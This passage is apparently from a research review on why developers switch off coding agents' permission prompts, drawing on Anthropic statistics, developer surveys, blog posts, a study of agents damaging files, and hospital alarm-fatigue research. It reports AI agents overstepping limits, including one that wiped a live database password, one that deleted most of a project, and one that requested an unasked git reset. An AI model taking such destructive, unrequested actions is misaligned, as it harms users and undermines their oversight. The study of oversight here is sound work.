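These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions in each mode its systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm whenever its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. If auto mode sessions are less likely to be flagged than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage is larger than these percentages suggest.

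Auto mode was optional at the time, and the users who turned it on may have had different projects, habits and skills from those who didn't. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more code changes, but that could partly reflect who chose the mode. Longer sessions give an agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse if its users let the agent run for longer. Anthropic doesn't report the length or number of sessions in each group, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap between the groups might be chance.

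"Manually approved" may also cover actions that nobody approved at the time. Allow rules still apply in manual mode, including the broad ones for Python that auto mode ignores. A harmful script in a manual session may have run without a prompt because of a rule set months earlier. The 6.3% could then include harmful actions that people approved at a prompt as well as some they were never asked about. Quicker alerts could not prevent the second kind. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to check whether each harmful action triggered a prompt and, if so, how long the prompt went unanswered.

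## Surveys and interviews with developers

Company logs record how often people approve prompts, but researchers have to ask developers why. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The survey ended early for eight who said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and the other 107 answered the questions about permissions.

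### How closely developers say they read prompts

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose several answers, and some said they look mainly at one part of a request, such as the file it names (31.8%). Most (76.6%) said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain administrator rights.

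The answers depend a good deal on the wording. Elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about requests over time, but only 25.2% described their attention as limited or declining. Salerno and colleagues think even 33.6% is probably too low because people were judging themselves, and some may not have noticed that they had stopped reading.

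If 47.7% of people read prompts carefully enough to refuse a clearly dangerous command, at least that share of the testers in Anthropic's test with planted commands should have refused it, but only 13.6% did. The two groups may have differed, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may be more careful than most. Still, the gap is wide enough that the survey figures probably overstate how much care people take.

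Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was much lower for any single type, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Because one type is enough to count toward the 64%, that group can easily include developers who check most requests. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

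Developers who carefully check the code an agent writes don't seem to check its actions much more carefully than other developers do. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

When developers review finished code, they can look at it as often as they like, but at an approval prompt they have to predict what a command will do, usually in the middle of something else. The two habits are still somewhat related, as developers who inspected *diffs*, which list the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review.

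### Reasons for approving without reading

Salerno's interviewees talked mostly about how many requests there were and how similar they were. One read each request before answering and found it exhausting. Another said it was impossible to get through them all, and had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after repeated requests for similar things. A third sometimes bypassed permissions straight away, complaining that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and that this defeated the purpose of working faster.

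A faster alert would hardly help someone who approves a prompt every ten seconds, because they are already at the screen. If they walked away, they would only come back sooner to approve another ten seconds of work.

Time pressure was another reason. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Late alerts could add to this pressure, because a developer who has lost half an hour by not noticing that the agent had stopped has less time to read the remaining prompts. However, the interviewee didn't mention such delays, and most deadline pressure has other causes.

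Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of survey respondents said they were more likely to grant permission there. A developer may sensibly decide that an agent's commands aren't worth reading if it can reach only a disposable copy of a project, so these answers don't necessarily show fatigue.

Some prompts are also hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports, found uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. One of Salerno's interviewees had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. People have less reason to read prompts once they learn that doing so tells them little.

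The same study found automatic approval in 80 reports. According to the study, users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. This is the most direct statement of the policy explanation in this literature, but the study doesn't report how many of the 80 users gave that reason themselves.

### Where approval fits into supervision

Developers have other ways to keep an agent under control. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight:

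- *A priori control* means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, for instance by listing things it must never delete.
- *Co-planning* means working out the approach together with the agent, often by splitting the task into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result.

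Approval prompts don't fit into any one of these. Choosing a permission policy is a form of a priori control, but users answer the prompts while the agent is working. Participants rarely did any real-time monitoring and talked most about post hoc review. Many gave their agents tasks that took a minute or less, so they could wait for the result.

Salerno's survey, a year later, found more involvement during the work. Of the respondents, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, while 50.5% set limits in advance and 52.3% checked the result at the end. Letting the agent run with little active monitoring was also common, at 40.2%.

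A developer who plans to review the result may regard approval prompts as redundant. That is reasonable for code changes, which are usually easy to revert, but less so for a command that uploads a password, because the leak may not show up in the finished code and a later review can't undo it.

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents before designing an agent that adjusts how often it consults the user. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected came up. With so few respondents, the true share preferring milestones could be anywhere from about 30% to 74%, even if the sample were random.

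Only two of the 21 developers wanted to be asked purely on the basis of risk, which is roughly what a permission policy tries to do. This may be because their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get past code review. A check at a milestone helps catch these, but a prompt about a single shell command usually doesn't. Most participants in Zhou's experiment also preferred checks along the way, so developers don't seem to object simply to being asked.

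Wu and colleagues found more interest in risk-based checks. In their survey, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Respondents to this survey could choose several occasions, so they could select both milestone checks and warnings about risk.

These preferences support the policy explanation, since few respondents would choose a prompt for every routine command. They don't rule out the latency explanation, because developers can often predict when a milestone will come and plan to be back in time. Milestone checks might therefore reduce how often developers notice prompts late, as well as the number of unnecessary prompts.

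How much autonomy an agent gets also depends on the developer. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Some people may be comfortable with less checking, and quicker alerts or fewer prompts might not change that.

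### Developers who know about accidents

In Wu's survey, developers who had heard of problems with agents read prompts less carefully than those who had not. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported knowing of none.

Heavy use could explain much of this gap, so the gap doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, which could wear down their attention. For a made-up example, suppose 90 of 100 heavy users and 50 of 100 light users know of an incident. Suppose also that 80% of heavy users and 40% of light users often approve without close review, whether or not they know of one. Then 66% of those who know of an incident often approve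 without close review, compared with 47% of the rest, even though the knowledge has no effect.

Wu and colleagues tried to remove this kind of *confounding*, in which a third factor influences both of the things being compared, by adjusting for how often and how long respondents had used agents and how they were recruited. Before the adjustment, developers who knew of an incident had 3.02 times the odds of approving without close review compared with those who didn't. After it, they still had 2.76 times the odds, so these factors explain little of the gap.

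But frequency of use is a rough measure of how many prompts someone sees. About half of the respondents used agents daily, which could mean one short task or five agents running all day. The researchers didn't measure the number of prompts, which could still explain much of the difference.

The causation might also be reversed, since a developer who approves carelessly may know about an incident because they caused it. Some of the incidents also had little to do with prompts. One example in the survey was generated code that contained passwords, which closer attention to approval requests wouldn't necessarily have prevented. People who tend to tick many boxes in a survey would also report both more incidents and more types of careless approval. Wu and colleagues found the same association after leaving out 12 people who gave identical answers for all seven actions, but this excludes only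 the most obvious cases.

The result suggests that warning people about accidents may not be enough to make them read prompts. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving without close review more often than other respondents for six of the seven action types.

### Whether anyone asked about late prompts

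None of these studies reports asking about notification latency, or whether discovering a prompt late had ever led someone to switch prompts off. Dhanorkar and colleagues' published interview guide includes questions about what developers do while an agent runs and whether they ever feel stuck, but none about alerts. Two further studies, on how people wait for agents and how they supervise them, are closer to the subject but don't ask about approval prompts.

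| Study | Participants | Closest subject to a late prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviewed, 107 surveyed about permissions | How people handle requests they have seen |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 surveyed | The mental effort of monitoring agents during other work and of handling interruptions |
| Shukla and colleagues | 21 surveyed | When agents should check in |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 interviewed | What developers do while an agent runs |
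| Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* | 12 interviewed | What people do while they wait for an agent |
| Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation* | 19 observed | When developers watch an agent and when they leave it |

Nobody asked the interviewees about late prompts, so their silence on the subject isn't evidence against the latency explanation. Many people don't mention a problem unless someone asks. If late prompts seriously bother one developer in five, and one in four of those would raise the subject unasked, there is about a 40% chance that none of 18 interviewees would mention it.

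A gap like this can carry over from interviews to a survey. Salerno and colleagues based their survey's answer options on what interviewees had said and left out very specific points to keep it short. Respondents could add their own answers to several questions but did so only 21 times across seven questions.

Wu and colleagues asked developers an open-ended question about what one thing they would fix or add to their agents. Of the 97 usable answers, 60% concerned reliability, such as getting the work right or remembering the project. The other categories were seeing what the agent does, limiting what it may do and undoing its mistakes. At least seven answers fit none of these, and the researchers don't say what they were about. Better alerts are evidently not most developers' first wish. But a developer who could make only one change might well choose an agent that writes correct code,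 even if late prompts were why they used bypass mode.

There is some evidence that people are slow to notice when an agent has stopped. Pu and colleagues asked 12 daily users of agents, all at one large technology company, to describe their most recent waits. Eleven had switched to other work while waiting, and seven had used their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to predict how long an agent would take, and one said it could be anything from five seconds to an hour. This person also missed the end of a run "all the time", despite watching for it. The remark is about finished work, but a blocked agent would be just as easy to miss.

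Park and colleagues watched 19 developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each and then asked them to draw how they supervise agents. Participants distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some planned another task and one watched YouTube. They waited mainly when they expected the agent to keep going without them. In the framework drawn from these sessions, a run ends when the agent finishes or the developer stops it, and there is no step where the agent pauses to ask for approval. Approval prompts may have been rare in the sessions, or participants may not have thought them important enough to draw.

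Park and colleagues also analysed discussions on Reddit, where one developer described setting up monitors for agents that were "hung or stuck in place". These agents may have crashed or been looping rather than waiting for approval, but the monitors resemble the Bike4Mind writer's response to late noticing.

Keeping track of agents during other work also takes effort. In Wu's survey, 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, though 83% said agents reduced their workload. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction with their work (correlation 0.34).

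These developers were also somewhat more likely to admit approving code they didn't fully understand (a correlation of 0.24), as were people who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding (0.22). Both correlations are weak, and they concern approving code, not commands. The question about interruptions also combines several complaints, since people may find requests demanding because they are frequent, are hard to understand or interrupt their thinking.

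A reliable alert could let people concentrate on other work instead of repeatedly glancing at their terminals in case an agent has stopped. This would help them even if they read the prompts no more carefully.

### Who took part

The two surveys make it hard to learn about people who have switched the prompts off. Salerno's survey ended early for the eight people who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and some of them may have used bypass mode from the start. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow rules, so a developer who had allowed every shell command might have answered that they often approve such commands without close review, or that the question didn't apply. Neither survey compares people in bypass mode with people who still answer prompts.

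Recruitment may also have skewed the samples. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid participants through their own contacts, social media and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions. Twelve of Dhanorkar's 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers. Nearly all of Shukla's respondents had at least eight years of programming experience, so their preferences may not match those of beginners, who might not know which milestones to choose.

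Many of the 583 responses that Wu and colleagues received looked careless or fraudulent. They kept 203 and excluded 251 of the others mainly because people had finished too quickly. The exclusions were probably necessary, since bots can now complete online surveys convincingly. But if some of those 251 were real developers who rush through forms, they may well rush through approval prompts too, and the survey would then make developers look more careful than they are.

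## Public reports of missed prompts and disabled checks

The surveys had no questions about late prompts, but some developers have complained about them in public. zubrock's *Stop Missing Claude Code Permission Prompts* (2026), a blog post from 13 May, describes switching to the messaging app Slack for "literally 30 seconds" and returning to find that Claude Code had been waiting five minutes for permission to write a file. Those two figures can't both be right. The five minutes may be an exaggeration, or zubrock may have been away for longer than it felt, like the Microsoft employees who seemed largely unaware of how long they had spent away from their work after an alert.

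zubrock reports losing five to ten minutes to each missed prompt, and tried several kinds of alert. The usual notification event didn't fire reliably in Claude Code's desktop app, which fits Anthropic's statement that older versions of the app lacked the permission alert. zubrock then attached a sound to the event that fires whenever Claude Code asks for permission, and kept the prompts.

In *Claude Code Needs Notifications*, js-koo, who usually has four terminals open, describes a longer wait. Claude Code once asked to create a file, but no alert appeared, and js-koo lost an hour. Checking the terminals by hand became tedious, so js-koo built a notifier and kept answering the prompts.

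Mauro's *Claude Code kept getting stuck while I was AFK* ("away from keyboard") describes an alert that covered only some requests. Mauro had connected Claude Code to Slack so that it could send him questions, and he answered a couple on the way to the gym. Then the messages stopped. After his workout he found the agent waiting for him to approve a `git reset`, which he hadn't asked for. With some options, this command can discard unsaved changes to code. Permission prompts appeared only in the terminal, so he couldn't see this one from his phone.

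The prompt held up the agent until he got back to his laptop, but it was useful, because in bypass mode the agent would presumably have run the command while he was exercising. He extended the Slack connection to permission prompts and now promotes the resulting tool.

tan, in *I built a tool that fixes Claude Code's most annoying problem*, describes coming back after 20 minutes to an agent that had been halted the whole time without any alert. tan's tool shows a notification and brings the terminal to the front. The post rejects a "trust everything" switch, but says that feedback on the tool has mostly been about finer control, so tan plans to let users list commands that can run without approval. If that summary is accurate, people who had solved the problem of late noticing still wanted fewer prompts.

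Bringing the terminal to the front can make a user answer a prompt by accident. In an online discussion where Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, answered complaints, one user reported that clicking the terminal window to select it had counted as approving a request. A tool that selects the window automatically avoids the click, but someone typing in another program could then answer a prompt unintentionally.

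*How I Stopped Losing Time to Stalled Claude Code Sessions*, a post by Claude Code Notifier, describes a week in which the developer recorded every return to a session that was waiting for input. The average wait was 34 minutes. The post doesn't give the number of waits, and it counts questions from the agent along with permission prompts. It also estimates that the developer lost more than two hours a day to the waits, but the developer may have been doing useful work in that time, and two sessions that stalled together would count twice. The developer sells a phone app for answering prompts, and so has a commercial interest in reporting long waits.

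### Alerts that fail or mislead

An alert for one event can make another event easier to miss. In *Add sound when a confirmation is needed*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users explain that Cursor played a sound when an agent finished but not when it needed approval. One user would wait for the sound, then find that the agent had stopped to ask about deleting a file. In *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, HanakoAbsed similarly warns that a Codex user may think a halted agent is still working.

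Alerts that work only some of the time may be just as misleading. In *[macOS] No alert when agent requires user input*, a thread about a March 2026 version of Cursor, a user reported that notifications had become rare. Cursor's staff replied that system notifications are off by default, but the user had already turned them on. Staff also said that unreliable notifications were a known problem with no date for a fix. The user said the bug did not stop them from using Cursor.

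Some people miss prompts that are in front of them. Cursor's staff explain in *Cursor not playing notification sound when awaiting user input to confirm command* that it deliberately mutes its approval sound when the relevant chat is open, but the user who complained evidently wanted a sound even then.

Users of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, have made similar requests. In *Add a distinct sound notification whenever user input/authorization is required*, davidbragat reported often noticing approval requests "much later" but still wanted tight control over sensitive actions. Another user in the thread found the lack of a notification inconvenient but said they didn't trust Antigravity to run without confirmations, which is apparently why they put up with the waiting.

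These people complained that their alerts never appeared, appeared unreliably or covered the wrong event, not that they came a few seconds late. Some developers of alert tools add a delay on purpose. One who posted in the Antigravity thread makes an extension for Claude Code that stays silent for the first ten seconds by default, longer than Claude Code's own six, so that people already looking at the prompt don't hear a sound. Claude Code Notifier suppresses alerts whenever the terminal is the active window, because people who get needless alerts learn to ignore the rest. zubrock and tan preferred immediate alerts, but they were complaining about waits of minutes.

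An immediate alert might matter more when an agent halts early. makandra cards' *How to get notified when Claude Code needs your input* describes the frustration of returning after a while to an agent that had needed input ten seconds into the task. A working alert would probably have reached that developer before they left the desk, and a six-second delay would seldom change that.

### Complaints from people at the keyboard

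Other developers see every prompt and object to how many there are. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes being in the middle of a software release when Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time to run `gcloud logging read`, which retrieves logs from Google's cloud service. The developer had already approved the command several times in that session.

The writer first tried to solve this with more than 80 rules, each allowing one kind of command. According to the post, Claude Code kept asking anyway because it often chained several commands on one line, which triggered a prompt even when the rules allowed each command. After a week the writer gave up and allowed every shell command except three that would wipe the disk or the home folder. The new rule also replaced 226 permissions that had built up in one project's settings. It lets the agent deploy software to customers without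 asking, and the writer relies on the agent not to do so unless told to.

A faster alert would not have helped here. The writer did not start out wanting to give up control, since the narrow rules would have kept prompts for unfamiliar commands. This fairly careful user seems to have adopted a blanket rule because the permission policy repeated questions they had already answered.

In *Feature Request*, an issue in Codex's public tracker, JamesR404v2 wrote that he often had to approve dozens of low-risk commands such as `ls`, which lists files. Allowing everything would have removed the check on commands that delete work, so he asked for lists of allowed and forbidden commands.

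In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Jim Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, says that after a handful of harmless requests he approves the next one because the last ten were fine. By then he is effectively in bypass mode, except that he has to sit at the keyboard. He recommends using bypass mode openly and limiting the agent's passwords and access rights so that it can't do much damage. That could protect a company's databases, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting unsaved work on the developer's own machine.

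James Phoenix writes in *YOLO Mode Configuration* that he uses bypass mode because a prompt every few minutes breaks his concentration, and that he relies on tests and version control to catch mistakes.

Some people give reasons for switching off prompts that have little to do with delay or the number of prompts. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in October 2025 that bypass mode lets him leave Claude alone with a hard problem and do something else entirely. He gave one such job to an agent in a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer. An alert would tell him when to come back, but he values not having to come back. *Dangerously Skip Permissions* describes what sounds more like growing trust than annoyance. As better models came out, its writer stopped writing code, then stopped reviewing it, and finally turned on bypass mode, each time asking what would stop them from being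 "the limiting factor".

Another programmer, Steve Yegge, gave his agents more and more freedom to see how far he could push their productivity. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Yegge says that one of them wiped the password to a live database and locked his network.

*Annoyed by Claude Code permission prompts?*, the account closest to the latency explanation, describes both an agent that interrupts every few seconds and coming back after ten minutes to find it stopped at the first unfamiliar command. The writer rejects bypass mode as too risky for research data and recommends auto mode, along with allow rules for commands that are clearly safe. A long unnoticed wait therefore seems able to make someone want fewer prompts instead of better alerts, but the writer was also tired of the constant requests, so it's unclear whether the wait alone would have been enough.

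### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were issues on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

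They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't been shown to cause damage. They read 100 reports themselves and defined a set of labels for the causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions. In describing their method, they don't say how often they and the agent agreed.

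A report could have more than one cause. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, failures in the surrounding software to 218, and problems with user review to 105. Among the user review reports, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough, including six that involved both.

In one uninformative prompt, Codex asked the user to approve a dense script of several chained commands just to replace a single word in a file. The option to stop asking covered `sed -i`, so a user who chose it to get past the confusing request would also have let Codex edit other files without approval.

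Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to always allow actions. Their labels don't record why users turned on automatic approval, so they draw on earlier work about decision fatigue to explain it. At least one of their cases suggests a different reason, that a protection got in the way of a particular task. A Cursor user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Their description of the report doesn't mention a long run of prompts.

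The study couldn't have found much evidence for the latency explanation even if that explanation were right. An agent that is halted for an hour damages no files, so a complaint about it wouldn't qualify for the collection. If the frustrated user then switched to bypass mode and lost some files, the report would count as automatic approval. Some of the 80 reports may have started that way.

The counts also don't measure how dangerous bypass mode is. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, only slightly more than the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This small difference doesn't establish that bypass mode hardly raises the risk, because the reports cover other products and earlier years, and some people who lost files may not have mentioned which mode they were using.

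### Who writes these reports

Developers who built or installed alert tools generally kept their prompts. Those who turned on bypass mode or allowed every command mostly complained about interruptions or wanted to work faster, and none of them said they did it because of a missed prompt. This pattern supports the policy explanation, but less strongly than it seems to, because the two groups have different reasons to post reports.

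Public reports may undercount developers who respond to missed prompts by turning on bypass mode. Doing so takes ten seconds and gives them nothing to announce, while people who build alert tools have something to show and often something to sell. Suppose 100 developers get fed up with missed prompts, and 90 turn on bypass mode while ten build alert tools. If only the tool builders write about it, every published account will describe a developer who kept the prompts on.

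Counting complaints doesn't solve this problem. zubrock mentions hundreds of people with the same problem on GitHub, and the requests for sounds on Cursor's forum have a few likes each. But people who have switched their prompts off have little reason to vote for a better alert. Reports of damage have a similar bias. Among the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered, 40% caused harm that couldn't be undone, but people who restored their files with one command were probably less likely to report the incident.

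The accounts show that agents sometimes wait unnoticed for minutes or longer, and that a working alert can solve this for some users. They can't show whether a working alert would lead anyone to turn off bypass mode, because the people who describe fixing their alerts were still using prompts at the time.

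## Field records of older alarms that people ignored or switched off

People switched off warnings long before coding agents existed. In 1988, Robert Sorkin published a paper titled *Why are people turning off our alarms?* Hospitals and software companies have since collected records of alarms and alerts in ordinary use over months or years. Some also changed how many alerts people received or how the alerts arrived, so we can roughly compare the effects of frequency and delay.

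### How false alarms lead people to disable a warning

In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley use *misuse* to mean relying on automation too much and *disuse* to mean neglecting or underusing it. They write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the danger occurs.

Suppose a gas detector takes a reading every hour, and a dangerous leak happens about once a year. At a sensitive setting, the detector catches 99% of leaks and gives a false alarm on 1% of readings, or about 88 times a year. At a less sensitive setting, it catches 90% of leaks and gives about nine false alarms a year. If the owner disconnects the detector after a month at the sensitive setting, it will catch only about 8% of leaks over the year, compared with 90% for a detector left connected at the less sensitive setting.

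The owner has an understandable reason to disconnect the alarm. At the sensitive setting, only about one alarm in 90 is real. The owner has to go and check each false one, and each makes the next seem more likely to be false. Alerting the owner sooner wouldn't change the proportion of false alarms.

Turning on bypass mode is disuse of the permission check. It can also be misuse of the agent, because the user now relies on the agent alone to avoid damage.

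### Nurses who had heard many needless alarms

Bedside monitors in hospitals sound an alarm when, for example, a patient's heart rate or blood oxygen leaves a set range. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They called an alarm *actionable* if it was correct and staff responded, or should have responded, by treating the child or consulting a colleague at the bedside.

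In intensive care, 12.9% of alarms about a child's condition were actionable, compared with 1.0% on the general ward. OpenAI's automated reviewer refused a similar share, about 1%, of Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox.

The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child over the previous two hours. The last column comes from a statistical model that Bonafide and colleagues fitted to the response times.

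| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Time by which nurses had answered half | Time by which nurses had answered three quarters | Modelled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
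| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward between the lowest and highest levels of exposure to needless alarms. The ward figures are uneven. Nurses' median response time was slightly shorter after 80 or more needless alarms than after fewer than 30, but a quarter of the new alarms in the 80-or-more group went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. That group contains only 58 alarms, perhaps from a handful of children.

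Bonafide and colleagues say that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern but don't claim to have proved it. Their sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. A nurse may also have just left the room and known why the monitor kept sounding.

Slow delivery probably explains little of the wait. Most of these alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, yet the ward's median response time for all alarms in an empty room was 9.8 minutes. The message gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse couldn't tell from it whether to hurry.

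Nurses seem to have had other ways of telling which alarms needed action. In a later study, researchers filmed 551 hours of care for 100 children. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to *Study*, a news item in Becker's Hospital Review. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, whose staff ran the study, reports an average response time of seven minutes overall but less than one minute for actionable alarms.

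Much of the slowness may therefore be good judgment by nurses who know their patients. Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, showed no comparable skill. But the hospital's figure may overstate the nurses' skill. If the later study defined "actionable" as the earlier one did, an alarm could count as actionable because a nurse arrived in time to treat the child, while an alarm for a similar problem that passed before anyone came might not.

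*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses silenced, delayed answering, ignored or deactivated 61.1% of alarms without investigating the cause. After the unit introduced a manual on handling alarms, the share was 53.06%. The figures count late responses and deactivated alarms together, so they don't show how often nurses switched an alarm off.

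### Waiting before the alarm sounds

Hospitals have also considered delaying alarms. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit*, recorded alarms and worked out how many would not have sounded if the monitor had waited a few seconds.

According to *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a commentary on the study, 34% of the alarms stopped by themselves with no staff in the room. A 14-second delay would have cut ineffective and ignored alarms by 51%. A 19-second delay would have cut them by 67%, from 934 to about 308, and adding software that recognised routine care, such as washing or repositioning a patient, would have reduced them to 274.

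McGrath, Perreard and colleagues (2022) made a similar calculation from over 150,000 hours of monitoring on general wards. Lowering the blood oxygen level that triggers an alarm from 88% to 80% would have removed 88% of oxygen alarms. Adding a 15-second delay would have removed 71% of the rest, leaving three to four of every 100 original alarms. Lowering the trigger level resembles loosening a permission policy, because both change which events are considered worth alerting someone about.

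Both sets of figures are projections from recorded alarms, made without anyone responding to the quieter system. They therefore can't show whether nurses would have paid more attention to the remaining alarms, or whether a late alarm would have harmed any patient.

Delaying a hospital alarm can prevent unnecessary alerts, because a patient's oxygen level may recover within 15 seconds. A coding agent's permission request normally stays open until someone answers it, so delaying the alert doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

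### Alarms sent to pagers, phones and badges

Many hospitals forward bedside alarms to nurses' phones to reach them anywhere on the unit. Ohio State Health & Discovery describes these *secondary alarm notification systems* as a common way to reduce response times. They are the closest older parallel to faster alerts for a halted agent, because they can notify nurses sooner without changing what triggers an alarm.

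*Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* (Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 23 intensive care clinicians. When software detected signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it warned the clinician by pager, smartphone or an icon in the patient's electronic record, with the method chosen at random.

Staff took a median of 102 minutes to acknowledge a warning sent by pager and 169 minutes to acknowledge one in the record. With only 48 warnings instead of the planned 240, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). When staff completed the recommended treatment, they did so a median of 164 minutes after a pager warning and 159 minutes after a warning in the record.

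The acknowledgment times probably overstate how long clinicians took to notice a warning, because clinicians had to log in to the record to acknowledge it and often seem to have treated the patient first. Clinicians reported the same median tiredness with both methods, but the scale measured general fatigue and may have missed fatigue from alarms.

The smartphone alerts had worked in a pilot, but in all 22 cases during the trial the system failed to detect the app it needed and sent the warning by pager instead. Dziadzko and colleagues think the app probably wasn't running. Developers whose terminals display no alerts have a similar problem, but they usually have no pager as a backup.

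Devices that let people talk to each other directly have worked better. In some hospitals, technicians watch heart monitors from a central room and contact nurses when something looks wrong. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, describes how a team at Beaumont hospital first tried to standardise this procedure, which had no significant effect on response times while staff still used pagers and telephones. The team then tried badges that let a technician speak directly to a nurse.

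*A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) reports that replacing pagers with two-way devices significantly shortened the time to first contact. The change also raised the share of alarms for which staff completed the exchange from as low as 19% to as high as 100%. In a randomised comparison on a 68-bed cardiac unit, the median time to first contact was 0.5 minutes with two-way badges and 1.6 minutes with pagers.

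That is good evidence that better delivery can speed up a response, but the badges also let a technician explain what was wrong and the nurse reply at once. The saving of about a minute is small compared with what Bonafide and colleagues found on the ward, where the modelled response took 7.9 minutes longer after 80 or more needless alarms than after fewer than 30. The comparison is rough, because first contact comes before a nurse reaches the bedside and things other than needless alarms may have slowed the ward nurses.

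In *Perceptually Discriminating the Highest Priority Alarms Reduces Response Time*, Hansen, Patterson and colleagues (2021) studied a redesign of phone alarms at four hospitals, using data from 15 months before the change and 25 months after it. The redesign added a recorded voice to emergency alarms, which staff trigger themselves, so that nurses could tell them from other alarms, but it didn't make the emergency alarms reach the phones any sooner.

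The response time for emergency alarms fell from 26.9 to 22.3 seconds at the main hospital, from 127.1 to 52.4 seconds at the cardiac hospital and from 18.0 to 15.4 seconds at the cancer hospital. Nurses apparently responded faster because they could hear that an alarm mattered.

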